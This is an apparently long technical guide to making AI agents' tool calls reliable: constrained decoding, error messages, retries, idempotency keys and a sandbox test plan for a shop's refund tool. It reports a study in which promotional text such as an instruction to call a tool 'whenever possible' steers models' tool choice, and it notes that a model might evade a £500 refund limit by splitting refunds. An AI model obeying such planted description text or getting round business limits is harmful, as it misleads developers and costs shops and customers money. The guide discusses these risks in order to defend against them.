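*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the new probability of an allowed token as *p*/*Z*, where *p* is its original probability and *Z* is the sum of the original probabilities of all allowed tokens. Suppose that after `"A-1042"` the model assigns 0.5 to the comma, 0.3 to the closing brace and 0.2 to everything else. If only the comma and brace are allowed, *Z* is 0.8, so the comma rises to 0.625 and the brace to 0.375.

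An agent also writes ordinary text, so the sampler has to detect when a tool call begins. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models write a marker before JSON, which lets the software switch on the constraint at that point. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment where this went wrong. A JSON Schema constraint blocked the opening bracket of a tool call at every position, so the models stopped calling tools.

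### What the constraint guarantees

Anthropic guarantees that a strict tool's arguments match its schema and that the tool's name is one of those available, but not that the model picks the right values or the right tool. A valid call can still pass `A-1043` when the correct value is `A-1042`, or use `cancel_order` when the model should have called `refund_order`.

Refund calls still need to be validated and sometimes retried, although Anthropic also lists "No need to validate and retry tool calls" as a benefit of strict mode. Strict mode can't enforce a £500 maximum, and a reply that reaches its token limit can stop before the structured output is complete. The server also receives calls from clients that don't use strict mode.

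The surest way to get the right order number is to have the application supply it instead of the model. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. In its example, the customer has already picked an order from a menu, so the model gets a `submit_refund` tool with no parameters and the application supplies `order_id`. The shop could do this whenever a customer opens the chat from an order's page, though the model would still have to supply `amount`.

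### Limits and delays

In strict mode, each API supports only part of JSON Schema and limits the schema's complexity. When a request exceeds Anthropic's limit, the company suggests, among other fixes, marking fewer tools as strict. A team near the limit should keep strict mode for tools with side effects.

Compiling a new schema also takes time. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Structured outputs on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), Amazon's service compiles the schema into a grammar on the first request, which may take longer, and then stores the grammar for 24 hours, much as Anthropic does. A shop can send a harmless test request after each change to its tools so that no customer has to wait for the compilation.

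OpenAI gives a similar warning about the first request with a fine-tuned model. It adds that the stored schemas are not eligible for zero data retention, under which it keeps no customer data. Customer details, such as an `enum` of one person's order numbers, therefore don't belong in a schema.

### Whether constraints make answers worse

Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that constrained decoding can't make a model less accurate if the schema allows the right answer and the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. Many developers avoid constrained decoding because they believe it does. With the constraint on, the probability of the right answer is its original probability divided by the *Z* of every step, where *Z* is the total probability the model gave to the tokens the schema allows at that step. Each *Z* is at most 1, so the probability of the right answer can't fall.

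Their experiments used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several names. With the same reasoning text in both conditions, constraining the final answer raised accuracy for all six Qwen models compared, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Part of this gain came from making answers easier to extract, because the researchers marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't extract it. The tasks were puzzles and mathematics problems, with no tool calls.

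The proof is less reassuring for tool calls, because constraints also make valid but wrong answers more likely. Suppose 80% of unconstrained refund calls are right, 15% are invalid and 5% are valid but wrong. If constraints turn the invalid calls into right and wrong ones in the same ratio of 80 to 5, 94.1% of calls will be right and 5.9% wrong. The shop will complete more refunds on the first attempt, but it will also make more wrong ones. Without constraints, the server would have rejected the invalid calls before any money moved.

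Lee summarises earlier measurements in which asking a model for JSON lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format during generation lowered it by another 1.6. A developer who compares free text with strict JSON may therefore blame enforcement for a loss that comes mostly from the request for JSON. Small models seem to lose the most accuracy. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, following the schema can be a large part of the work. The concern is that the model will return a wrong answer in a valid format.

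Those earlier measurements excluded function calling, where a constraint can rule out whole answers. Lee tested this with 200 requests, each in two versions. In one version, the ten tools offered included a suitable one, and in the other it was missing, so the right answer was "None". Three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters answered in English and Korean. The constraint limited the answer to the ten names or "None", so the models could always decline.

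The constraint helped the models pick the right tool but often made them worse at declining. Compared with unconstrained one-line answers, it raised the smallest model's correct choices in English from 16.5% to 43.0% but lowered its correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%. Compared with completely free answers, it made refusals less accurate in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and more accurate in none.

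Lee also recorded how much probability the constraint removed. Below about 48%, the amount removed did not predict harm to the answer, but above that it strongly predicted harm. This suggests that a constraint is most likely to harm the answer when it blocks output the model was very likely to produce.

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* found the same trade-off. Besides the drop in reliability for Qwen2.5-3B, it reports that constrained generation raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of correct tool selection from 49.5% to 78.1% on a different benchmark.

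None of these experiments tested the large commercial models whose strict modes the shop would use. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) promises output that matches the schema with no effect on model performance, but Anthropic is describing its own product. OpenAI is more candid about the grammars that developers can write for custom tools, warning that a model may produce long or repetitive output that is valid but semantically wrong. It suggests tightening the grammar, explaining it in the tool's description or raising the reasoning effort.

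Strict mode is probably worth using on `refund_order` with a capable model, provided the model can still decline to call it. OpenAI's `tool_choice` setting lets the model decide by default. Setting it to `required` forces a call, even when a customer only wants to know the shop's refund policy. The model should also be free to reason before the call. Anthropic's grammar for structured answers, for example, leaves the model's thinking unconstrained.

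### Invented fields in a nested edit tool

It would be natural to expect that better models need constraints less. In July 2026, Ronacher reported a case where newer models followed a schema less well than older ones. The tool belonged to Pi, a coding agent, and replaced passages of text in a file. Its `edits` parameter took a list of objects, each with an `oldText` and a `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added a field that the schema didn't have:

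```json
{
  "oldText": "...",
  "newText": "...",
  "requireUnique": true
}
```

Other invented names included `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes` and `oldText2`. In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the two real fields were correct to the last byte. Pi rejected the calls anyway and had the model retry. Older Anthropic models didn't make this mistake, and neither did the OpenAI Codex models he tried.

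The failure depended heavily on context. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered it. Ronacher could reproduce it only with another user's transcripts, in which the model had read files and diagnosed a problem before writing a long edit. When he continued that user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier thinking from the history halved the failure rate, and he saw no failures with strict mode on.

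Ronacher explains these observations with a hypothesis about how Anthropic trains its models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a simpler edit tool with one old string, one new string and an optional `replace_all` flag. From reading Claude Code's compressed source code, Ronacher concluded that it silently fixes many bad calls and drops unexpected keys. If Anthropic trains models in a similar program, a call with a stray field would still complete the task and earn a reward, so training would do little to discourage such fields. The model may also have learned that an optional field can follow the two strings. In Pi's tool, the model has no name for that field, so it makes up a new one each time.

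This hypothesis fits where the invented keys appeared, right after a long `newText` string, where the model had to choose between a closing brace and a comma. But only Anthropic knows what its training environment accepts, and the hypothesis doesn't obviously explain why removing old thinking halved the failures. Pi's tool also requires the model to write a list of objects containing long passages of escaped text, which could cause mistakes whatever the training. Giving Opus 4.8 a flat version of Pi's tool in the same session would help separate the two explanations.

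Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly. The closest comment came from Cat Wu of Anthropic, who said in an interview published by Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the teams building Claude Code and training the models work closely together. That makes the hypothesis more plausible, but she was answering a general question and didn't mention malformed calls.

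There is little evidence on other models. Ronacher left out Claude Fable because he couldn't be sure his requests would reach it rather than Opus. Another developer building on Pi had the impression, but no measurements, that Fable got one edit in five or six wrong. Developers using any later model need to repeat the test, preferably with long transcripts from real sessions.

Willison (2026), commenting on the post, asked whether agents like Pi should carry several edit tools and use whichever suits the chosen model. He noted that OpenAI has trained its models to use a different mechanism called `apply_patch`. Carrying several tools might be worthwhile for a coding agent that makes hundreds of edits a day, but strict mode is much simpler for a shop with one refund tool. Ronacher had been sceptical of constrained decoding because it might affect quality, but this bug made him more favourable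 to it.

### Telling the model what went wrong

When a call does fail, the model can correct it only if the error reaches the conversation. The Model Context Protocol has two kinds of error, and clients treat them differently:

| | Protocol error | Tool execution error |
|---|---|---|
| Typical causes | Unknown tool, malformed request, server fault | Invalid arguments, failed API call, broken business rule |
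| Example | The model calls `refund_orders` | `amount` is the text "twenty" |
| How it arrives | As an error in place of a result | As a result with `isError` set to `true` |
| Does the client show it to the model? | It may | It should |

A server that reports invalid arguments as a protocol error may leave the model with no explanation. The specification's example of a good error message is "Invalid departure date: must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025." It includes the field, the rule, and the current date, which the model probably lacked.

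For `refund_order`, a server could return:

```json
{
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "INVALID_ARGUMENT: no refund made. amount must be a number in pounds, e.g. 12.50. Received the text \"twenty\"."
  }],
  "isError": true
}
```

Without the words "no refund made", a model that isn't sure might tell the customer that the money is on its way. The fixed code at the start lets the client recognise the kind of error without interpreting the sentence.

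Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, demonstrates how an agent responds to a vague error message and a specific one. The agent's first call for a $12,500 bank transfer left out a required approval code. When one server returned "transfer rejected", the agent stopped. The other server's message identified `compliance_approval_code` as a required property, and the agent copied the code from the user's prompt, tried again and completed the transfer.

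Caldeira deliberately removed the code from the first call, and his program attempts a repair only after a schema error, so the outcome was built into the design. His demonstration shows how recovery can work, but not how often it does. The only experiment so far on whether detailed error messages help, Sigdel and Baral's pilot, found no benefit, but the tiny model it tested never completed a task.

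Naming a missing field in an error message is also risky, because the model may invent a value to get the call accepted. Caldeira's rule is that the agent must never make up an approval code. The same applies to order numbers, so an error about a missing `order_id` should include "Ask the customer; do not guess."

When the missing fact has to come from a person, MCP offers a safer alternative to returning an error. The server can return an `input_required` result with a question and a small schema for the answer. The client asks the user and repeats the call with the response attached. For example, if an email address matches three orders, `refund_order` could return a question asking the customer to pick one, so the model could not choose for them.

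### Repairing a call without asking the model

Some clients fix a bad call themselves, which saves a round trip. According to Ronacher, Claude Code accepts `path` as an alias for `file_path` and converts values of the wrong type. Another coding agent, oh-my-pi, wraps a plain string in a list when the schema requires one. Pi lets developers attach a function that adjusts the arguments before validation, and its edit tool uses one to support sessions that began under an older schema.

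These repairs are reasonable when only one reading makes sense. A refund tool soon runs into cases with more than one:

| The model sends | Possible repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `"orderId": "A-1042"` | Rename it to `order_id` | Almost certainly what the model meant |
| `"amount": "20"` | Convert it to the number 20 | Fine, if the definition gives the unit |
| `"amount": "1,250"` | Remove the comma | Tries to refund £1,250, though the model may have meant £1.25 |
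| `"amount_pence": 2000` | Treat it as an alias of `amount` | Tries to refund £2,000 |
| `"amount_pence": 2000` | Drop the unknown key | Refunds the whole order, because `amount` is now missing |
| `"amount": 20, "currency": "EUR"` | Drop the unknown key | Refunds £20 instead of €20 |

Dropping the invented fields from calls to Pi's edit tool would have been harmless because they meant nothing. But an unknown field in `refund_order` may hold the call's most important fact, so the server should reject unknown fields on any tool that moves money. It should also validate every repaired call against the full schema.

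Silent repair also hides mistakes from the model and the developer. The model receives a successful result and may make the same mistake on the next call, and the error rate the developer measures is too low. A client that repairs a call should log the repair and add a note to the tool's result, such as "Accepted `orderId` as `order_id`. Use `order_id` next time."

### How much a retry helps

A low failure rate per call adds up over a long task. If 2% of calls fail, the chance that 20 calls in a row all succeed is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%. If the client allows one retry and it fixes 80% of failures, the share of calls that still fail drops to 0.4%, and the chance that all 20 succeed rises to 0.996<sup>20</sup>, or about 92%.

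| Retries allowed per call | Calls that still fail | 20-call tasks with no unresolved failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 92% |
| 2 | 0.08% | 98% |

The figures depend on two assumptions: one failed call doesn't make the next more likely to fail, and a second retry works as often as the first. The first assumption was wrong in Ronacher's case, where failures clustered in particular sessions. If one task in ten has a 20% failure rate and the others have none, the average is still 2%. But about 90% of tasks would finish without a failure even with no retries, while nearly all the tasks with the 20% rate would have at least one.

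The second assumption fails when the tool definition causes the rejection. If the schema defines `amount` as text but the code requires a number, the model will follow the schema and fail every time. Caldeira therefore recommends capping retries and fingerprinting each set of arguments, so that the client can refuse to send the same invalid call twice. One or two retries are enough for most tools. After that, the agent should pass the conversation to a person, and the developer should check the definition.

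### Refunds that must not run twice

Retrying is safe only if the first call changed nothing. For `refund_order`, the right response depends on how the call failed:

| What happened | Did the refund run? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The server rejected the arguments | No | Let the model correct the call |
| The order has already been refunded in full | Not this time | Stop and tell the customer |
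| The server reported that it was too busy to start | No | Send the same call again after a pause |
| The connection dropped before any answer came | Unknown | Find out before sending anything |

Caldeira separates the first two cases by their error messages, because rewriting the arguments won't resolve a business rejection. A model that keeps trying might even get around the rule, for example by splitting a refund above the £500 limit into two smaller ones.

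The dropped connection is the most dangerous case. The payment may have gone through before the connection failed, so a client that automatically retries could refund £20 twice. The model can cause the same problem by treating the timeout as an ordinary error and making a new call.

The usual protection against duplicate calls is an idempotency key, a unique code for one intended action. The client sends the key with the call, and the server stores it with the outcome. If a second call arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored outcome instead of repeating the action. An MCP message ID can't serve as this key because a repeated request gets a new ID.

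The client can create the idempotency key when someone confirms a refund and attach it to every attempt made under that confirmation. A second refund needs its own confirmation, so it gets its own key. The model shouldn't write the key, since it might produce a different one on the second attempt. A fingerprint of the arguments won't work either, because a customer who returns two £20 items from the same order is owed two refunds, and the second call would look like a repeat of the first.

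If the server doesn't support such keys, the client should never repeat `refund_order` automatically after a lost connection. It should first look up the refunds already recorded for the order. If the payment service may take a few minutes to show a new refund, the client has to wait that long before treating an empty list as proof that no refund was made.

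## Testing an agent against faulty and altered tool definitions

A tool definition can pass every check and still cause a particular model to make the wrong call. Developers have to run the agent on realistic requests to find out how often this happens. To identify which part of the definition is responsible, they have to change the part they suspect and run the agent again. Researchers call these deliberate changes perturbations.

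### Changing only the definition

A fair test keeps the task, the model and the tool's behaviour the same and changes one part of the definition at a time. Renaming a parameter therefore requires an adapter, a small program that translates the new name back before the call reaches the tool. If a test version renames `order_id` to `ref`, the adapter turns `{"ref": "A-1042"}` into `{"order_id": "A-1042"}`. Adapters can have bugs. Before testing up to 32 equivalent versions of the same tools, Liu and colleagues sent known correct calls through each version and checked that the effects were the same. About 50,000 of these checks exposed three errors in their conversion code.

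A single score can hide the trade-offs between versions, so the test should record six outcomes separately:

| Outcome | Measure | Example with `refund_order` |
|---|---|---|
| Request rejection | Share of requests the API refuses | `required` is a string instead of a list |
| Interface errors | Share of calls that break the tool's original schema | `amount` is "twenty" |
| Semantic errors | Share of valid calls that are wrong for the task | The model leaves out `amount` when the customer wants £20 |
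| Task success | Share of runs that end in the right state | The customer gets £20 back on the right order |
| Steps | Calls per run | The agent looks up the order three times |
| Harmful side effects | Share of runs with a change nobody wanted | The customer gets two refunds |

The server should check every translated call against the original schema, so that a version with a looser schema doesn't appear to cause fewer interface errors.

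*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 104 tasks and calculated three rates for tool calls. Name validity is the share of all calls that name an available tool. Schema compliance is the share of those validly named calls whose arguments match the schema. Execution success is the share of all calls that return a result without an error. GPT-5 scored 99.3% for schema compliance but only 0.68 out of 1 for task fulfilment. It made about 79 calls per task, so it still broke a schema roughly once every two tasks. *MCP-Bench* doesn't alter the tool definitions, so its compliance rates don't measure how well models cope with faulty ones.

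Task success should depend on what changed in the shop's records. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) counts a task as successful if the agent's changes include all the required ones. Taken literally, that rule would pass an agent that refunded the right order and then a wrong one. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) also lists "minefields", which are things the agent must not do. The shop's test needs to check for both required changes and forbidden actions.

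A tool's success message is weak evidence that the call worked. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a medical benchmark that returns success messages for changes to patient records, although no record changes. The benchmark's grader then relies on those messages. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang instead compare snapshots of the data from before and after each call. Across 34 tools that change data in four benchmarks, they confirmed seven defects. One tool added data to a suspended phone line, although its documentation required the line to be active.

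The scoring can also be too strict. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) inspected 13 calls that their program had marked wrong. Eleven of them differed from the expected answer only in format or wording, such as "the office" instead of "Office".

### Which changes do the most damage

Chattopadhyay and his co-authors also measured three kinds of change separately. They gave Qwen3.5-9B 300 requests from a benchmark of group conversations and compared its accuracy before and after each change:

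| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples or marketing language in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Renamed or reordered parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One similar tool added | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The first two drops amount to four and two requests. The "before" score varied by three requests between runs, so neither drop means much. Adding a similar tool caused nearly all of the decline in the score.

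Unrelated tools seem to matter less. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), padding the list to 128 tools from other domains lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points. Each condition had only 31 tasks, so the average loss was less than one task per model.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Their success rate averaged 97.9% with clean definitions and 91.8% with altered names, vaguer descriptions or similar tools. In 89% of the failures, the model chose the wrong tool. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 21 of 30 altered tasks, and on all 30 when the researchers put explicit aliases beside the altered names.

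A wrong choice of tool often leads to wrong arguments, so a test should record the first mistake in each run as well as the final error. In another experiment with 30 unclear requests, Zheng and colleagues told the model to reason about the tool's parameters. The number of successes stayed at 21, because most of the argument errors came from choosing the wrong tool.

Renaming parameters can do harm. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* reports that more familiar parameter names raised Llama 3.2 3B's rate of identifying parameters correctly from 20.0% to 23.8%. Names also matter when a model chooses between tools. Li and colleagues varied one part of a definition at a time and found that parameter schemas had the largest clear effect on tool choice in 19 of 30 combinations of task and model.

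*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby Tavor, 2025) tested agents with reworded requests and with related tools added to the list. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting drop at 13–19% and attributes many of the errors to mismatched parameter values. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, since exact matching often rejected good answers in the Qwen study.

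Changes to tool definitions do more harm on longer tasks. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model update the code and definitions of 123 MCP servers over several rounds, while trying to preserve what the tools already did. They then ran 201 tasks that needed several tools, and a model graded the results from 1 to 10. After five rounds, GPT-5.4's score for task fulfilment fell from 7.23 to 6.24, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points on average and changing a tool's description by 0.81, while removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13. Planning and reasoning errors rose by about a third, but schema violations did not rise significantly.

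These figures don't isolate the effect of the definition, because the code changed too. The models also scored lower on older, real versions of 50 servers than on the current ones, but that may be because the researchers generated the tasks for the current versions. A shop faces the same problem if it has tuned its agent's instructions to one version of a tool.

### How description text steers the choice

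In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, an early version of *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a tool's description. They took 258 requests that each needed one tool, added a second tool with the same interface, and edited only the added tool's description. They ran each pair in both orders because models tend to favour the tool listed first. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the one listed second in 13.6%.

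| Text added to the description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| A claim to be the most effective tool, with an instruction to call it whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| A usage example | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |
| "Developed by Google." | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |

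The first edit made a tool more than seven times as likely to be used, although it added no information about what the tool did. A shop should remove such claims from its own definitions and look for them in definitions from other servers.

The percentages can add up to more than 100 because a model can call both tools. With "Developed by Google." in one description, GPT-4.1 used at least one tool correctly in 78.9% of cases. The two rates therefore imply that it used both in about 34%. An agent that calls two equivalent refund tools could issue the same refund twice, so a test should count every call that moves money.

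### Training on randomised faults

Zhou and colleagues treat faults in tool calling as a gap between training and deployment, much like the gap between a robot's simulator and the real world. Their benchmark starts with 199 single-turn requests and has 22 perturbations, each based on a real bug report or an earlier study. They tested 21 models, mostly open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters:

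| What changes | Examples | Typical drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | Typos, reworded requests and descriptions | Under 5 points |
| Available tools | A duplicate name with wrong parameters, a similar tool | 10–20 points |
| Clues for choosing a tool | Misleading claims about cost or speed, abbreviated names | About 40 points |
| Response to the first call | Timeout, refused login, malformed data, "parameter no longer valid" | About 30 points |

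Larger models were not reliably sturdier. LoopTool's drop from misleading clues was 43 points with 8 billion parameters and 51 with 32 billion.

Roboticists often close their gap by randomising the simulator, so the researchers did the same with tool definitions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct calls, on about 4,000 examples. Each example had a random fault from the first three rows of the table. They compared the result with a public model trained by the same method on clean examples:

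| | Clean training | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without faults | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy with faults | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Drop from changes to the available tools | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| Drop from misleading clues | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Drop from failed first calls | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

The improvement on failed calls is surprising because the training contained none. The researchers suggest that the model learned to keep trying. Failures of this kind fell from 808 to 702, and the model gave up less often. But wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, calculated from the researchers' percentages. The benchmark also gives full credit for retrying the correct tool after a timeout. Retrying `refund_order` could issue a second refund, so a model that scores well here might be more dangerous for the shop.

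The method has been tried only on a model with 3 billion parameters and on single-turn requests, and most of the gap remains. Liu and colleagues found that training carried over poorly to new kinds of schema change. On four real benchmarks, reinforcement learning on several schema versions gained about 3 points on those versions and 0.3 points on others. A general habit such as persistence may transfer better than knowledge of a particular format. A team that uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way and has to rely on better definitions and checks.

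Repairing calls takes fewer resources. Chattopadhyay and co-authors validated each call from Qwen3.5-9B and, if it was invalid, gave the model the errors and one more attempt. On 200 requests with altered definitions, this raised accuracy from 59.0% to 79.5%, compared with 61.0% for simply asking again. This is stronger evidence for detailed error messages than Sigdel and Baral's pilot, although the repair step could also force the model to use the tool it had chosen. Validation can't catch a valid call with the wrong amount.

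### Mismatches the benchmarks leave out

Most of these benchmarks include similar tools. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), for instance, adds plausible but unnecessary ones to its 1,000 tasks. Fewer change units or allowed values. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) covers both in 400 requests and counts schema violations separately from wrong values. Its method for drawing the model's attention to the current schema cut schema violations by about 9 points but wrong values by less than 1. Unit conversions were the hardest, so a shop that changes `amount` from pounds to pence risks errors.

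None of the benchmarks above tests these mismatches:

- **A missing type or schema.** Even Sigdel and Baral's prose version was complete.
- **A schema that the API rejects or downgrades.** The benchmarks assume that the model receives a usable definition.
- **Damage by the client**, such as removing types or forwarding `null` for parameters that the model meant to leave out.
- **A description that gives the wrong unit or hides a side effect.** The misleading descriptions in *AgentRobustBench* concern cost and speed. The contradictions that Bellibatlu and colleagues found were already in the benchmarks they audited, and no one had put them there to test agents.

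These are also the mismatches most likely to send the wrong amount of money, so the shop has to test them itself.

### A sandbox test for `refund_order`

The shop can reuse the copy of its system and the payment test account that it set up for probing the tool, and reset both before each run. The starting version of `refund_order` should be the one the client actually sends, after any conversion. The shop can then prepare five altered versions:

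| Version | Change | Safe outcome when the customer asks for £20 |
|---|---|---|
| No types | Every parameter's schema becomes `{}`, but the descriptions stay | The server rejects `"20"` and the model corrects it |
| Renamed parameter | `amount` becomes `value`, and an adapter translates it | The model uses the new name |
| No schema | One line of prose and `{"type": "object"}` | The server rejects guessed names, or the agent asks for help |
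| Contradiction | The description asks for pence, but the code takes pounds | A check blocks the £2,000 refund |
| Similar tool | `issue_refund`, which gives store credit, joins the list | The customer gets £20 in money, once |

The contradiction tests the shop's safeguards more than it tests the model. The requests should include a £4 refund on a £600 order. The resulting value of 400 passes both the £500 limit and the price check, so only a person who reads the confirmation can stop the refund.

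The test then has five steps:

1. Without a model, send a known correct call through each version except the contradiction and confirm that it makes the right refund. For the contradiction, confirm that the code still takes pounds.
2. Write at least 110 different requests based on real conversations, and record the correct final state for each. Some should require no refund, such as a question about the returns policy or a request without an order number.
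3. Run every request with every version, using the same model, client and instructions. Turn strict mode off for this comparison, because it would reject some versions or change what the model can write. Test the release version separately with its real settings.
4. Put `refund_order` before `issue_refund` in half of the runs with the similar tool, and after it in the other half.
5. Compare snapshots of the orders and payments after each run, and record the six outcomes.

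### Why small tests mislead

Suppose one version of a definition succeeds 80% of the time and another 90%. With 20 runs of each, the worse version will tie with or beat the better one about a quarter of the time. A reliable comparison needs far more runs. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference), the approximate number per version is:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

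For rates of 80% and 90%, this formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or 196 runs. A slightly more exact formula gives 199, so about 200 independent runs per version is a good rule. Telling 80% from 85% takes about 900 runs per version.

Using the same requests for both versions can reduce the number, because some requests are easy or hard whichever definition the model gets. A paired test, such as McNemar's, looks only at the requests where one version succeeds and the other fails. The saving depends on how often that happens:

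| Only the better version succeeds | Only the worse version succeeds | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 8% | About 200 |
| 15% | 5% | About 155 |
| 12% | 2% | About 110 |

All three rows describe a 10-point difference. In the first row, the results of the two versions are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of requests needed. The test plan's minimum of 110 requests is based on the last row. If the two versions disagree more often in a trial run than in that row, the shop needs more requests.

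In *TRUSTDESC* (2026), an agent completed 175 of 208 tasks with the original tool descriptions. With descriptions generated to match the code, it completed 11 to 14 tasks it had previously failed, and failed fewer than two it had previously completed. If it gained 11 and lost 1, a paired test gives a p-value of about 0.006. Treating the results as two separate samples gives about 0.15, which would hide the improvement.

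Results for the same request tend to resemble each other, so running 20 requests ten times each does not give 200 independent runs. Repeats help find requests that sometimes fail, but new requests give better evidence of how the agent will handle new customers. The shop should also choose in advance which comparison it will use to decide on the release, because with five independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%.

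### Acceptance criteria and when to rerun

Reasonable criteria for releasing a new definition of `refund_order` are:

- Every API accepts the full set of tools with the settings the shop will use.
- No run refunds the wrong order, the wrong amount or the same item twice. One such refund blocks the release until someone has found and fixed the cause.
- Task success is at least 90%, and the confidence interval rules out a drop of more than 5 points from the current definition. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small test can miss a large drop.
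- The average number of steps rises by no more than a quarter, unless the extra steps are useful checks.
- With the altered definitions, the agent may fail to make a refund, but it must not make a wrong one.

The 90%, 5-point and one-quarter limits are starting points that each shop should adjust to its own costs. Even if 200 independent runs produce no wrong refunds, the true rate of wrong refunds could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a wrong refund. The refund limit, the order-ownership check and the customer's confirmation are therefore still needed after the agent passes.

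The shop should rerun the full test when it changes the model or the client, since a new client may convert the schema differently. It should also rerun the test when the tool list changes, even if `refund_order` itself is the same, because the agent may call a new tool instead. Such changes are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* reports that, across 515 servers, 32.5% of the original tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had been removed.

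The shop can trigger these reruns automatically by comparing fingerprints of the tool list that the client sends to the model. Fingerprints would miss the drifting responses that Chen and colleagues recorded, so the shop also needs a weekly test of about 20 requests. This test can catch a serious break between full tests, but it is too small to detect a fall from 90% to 80%.
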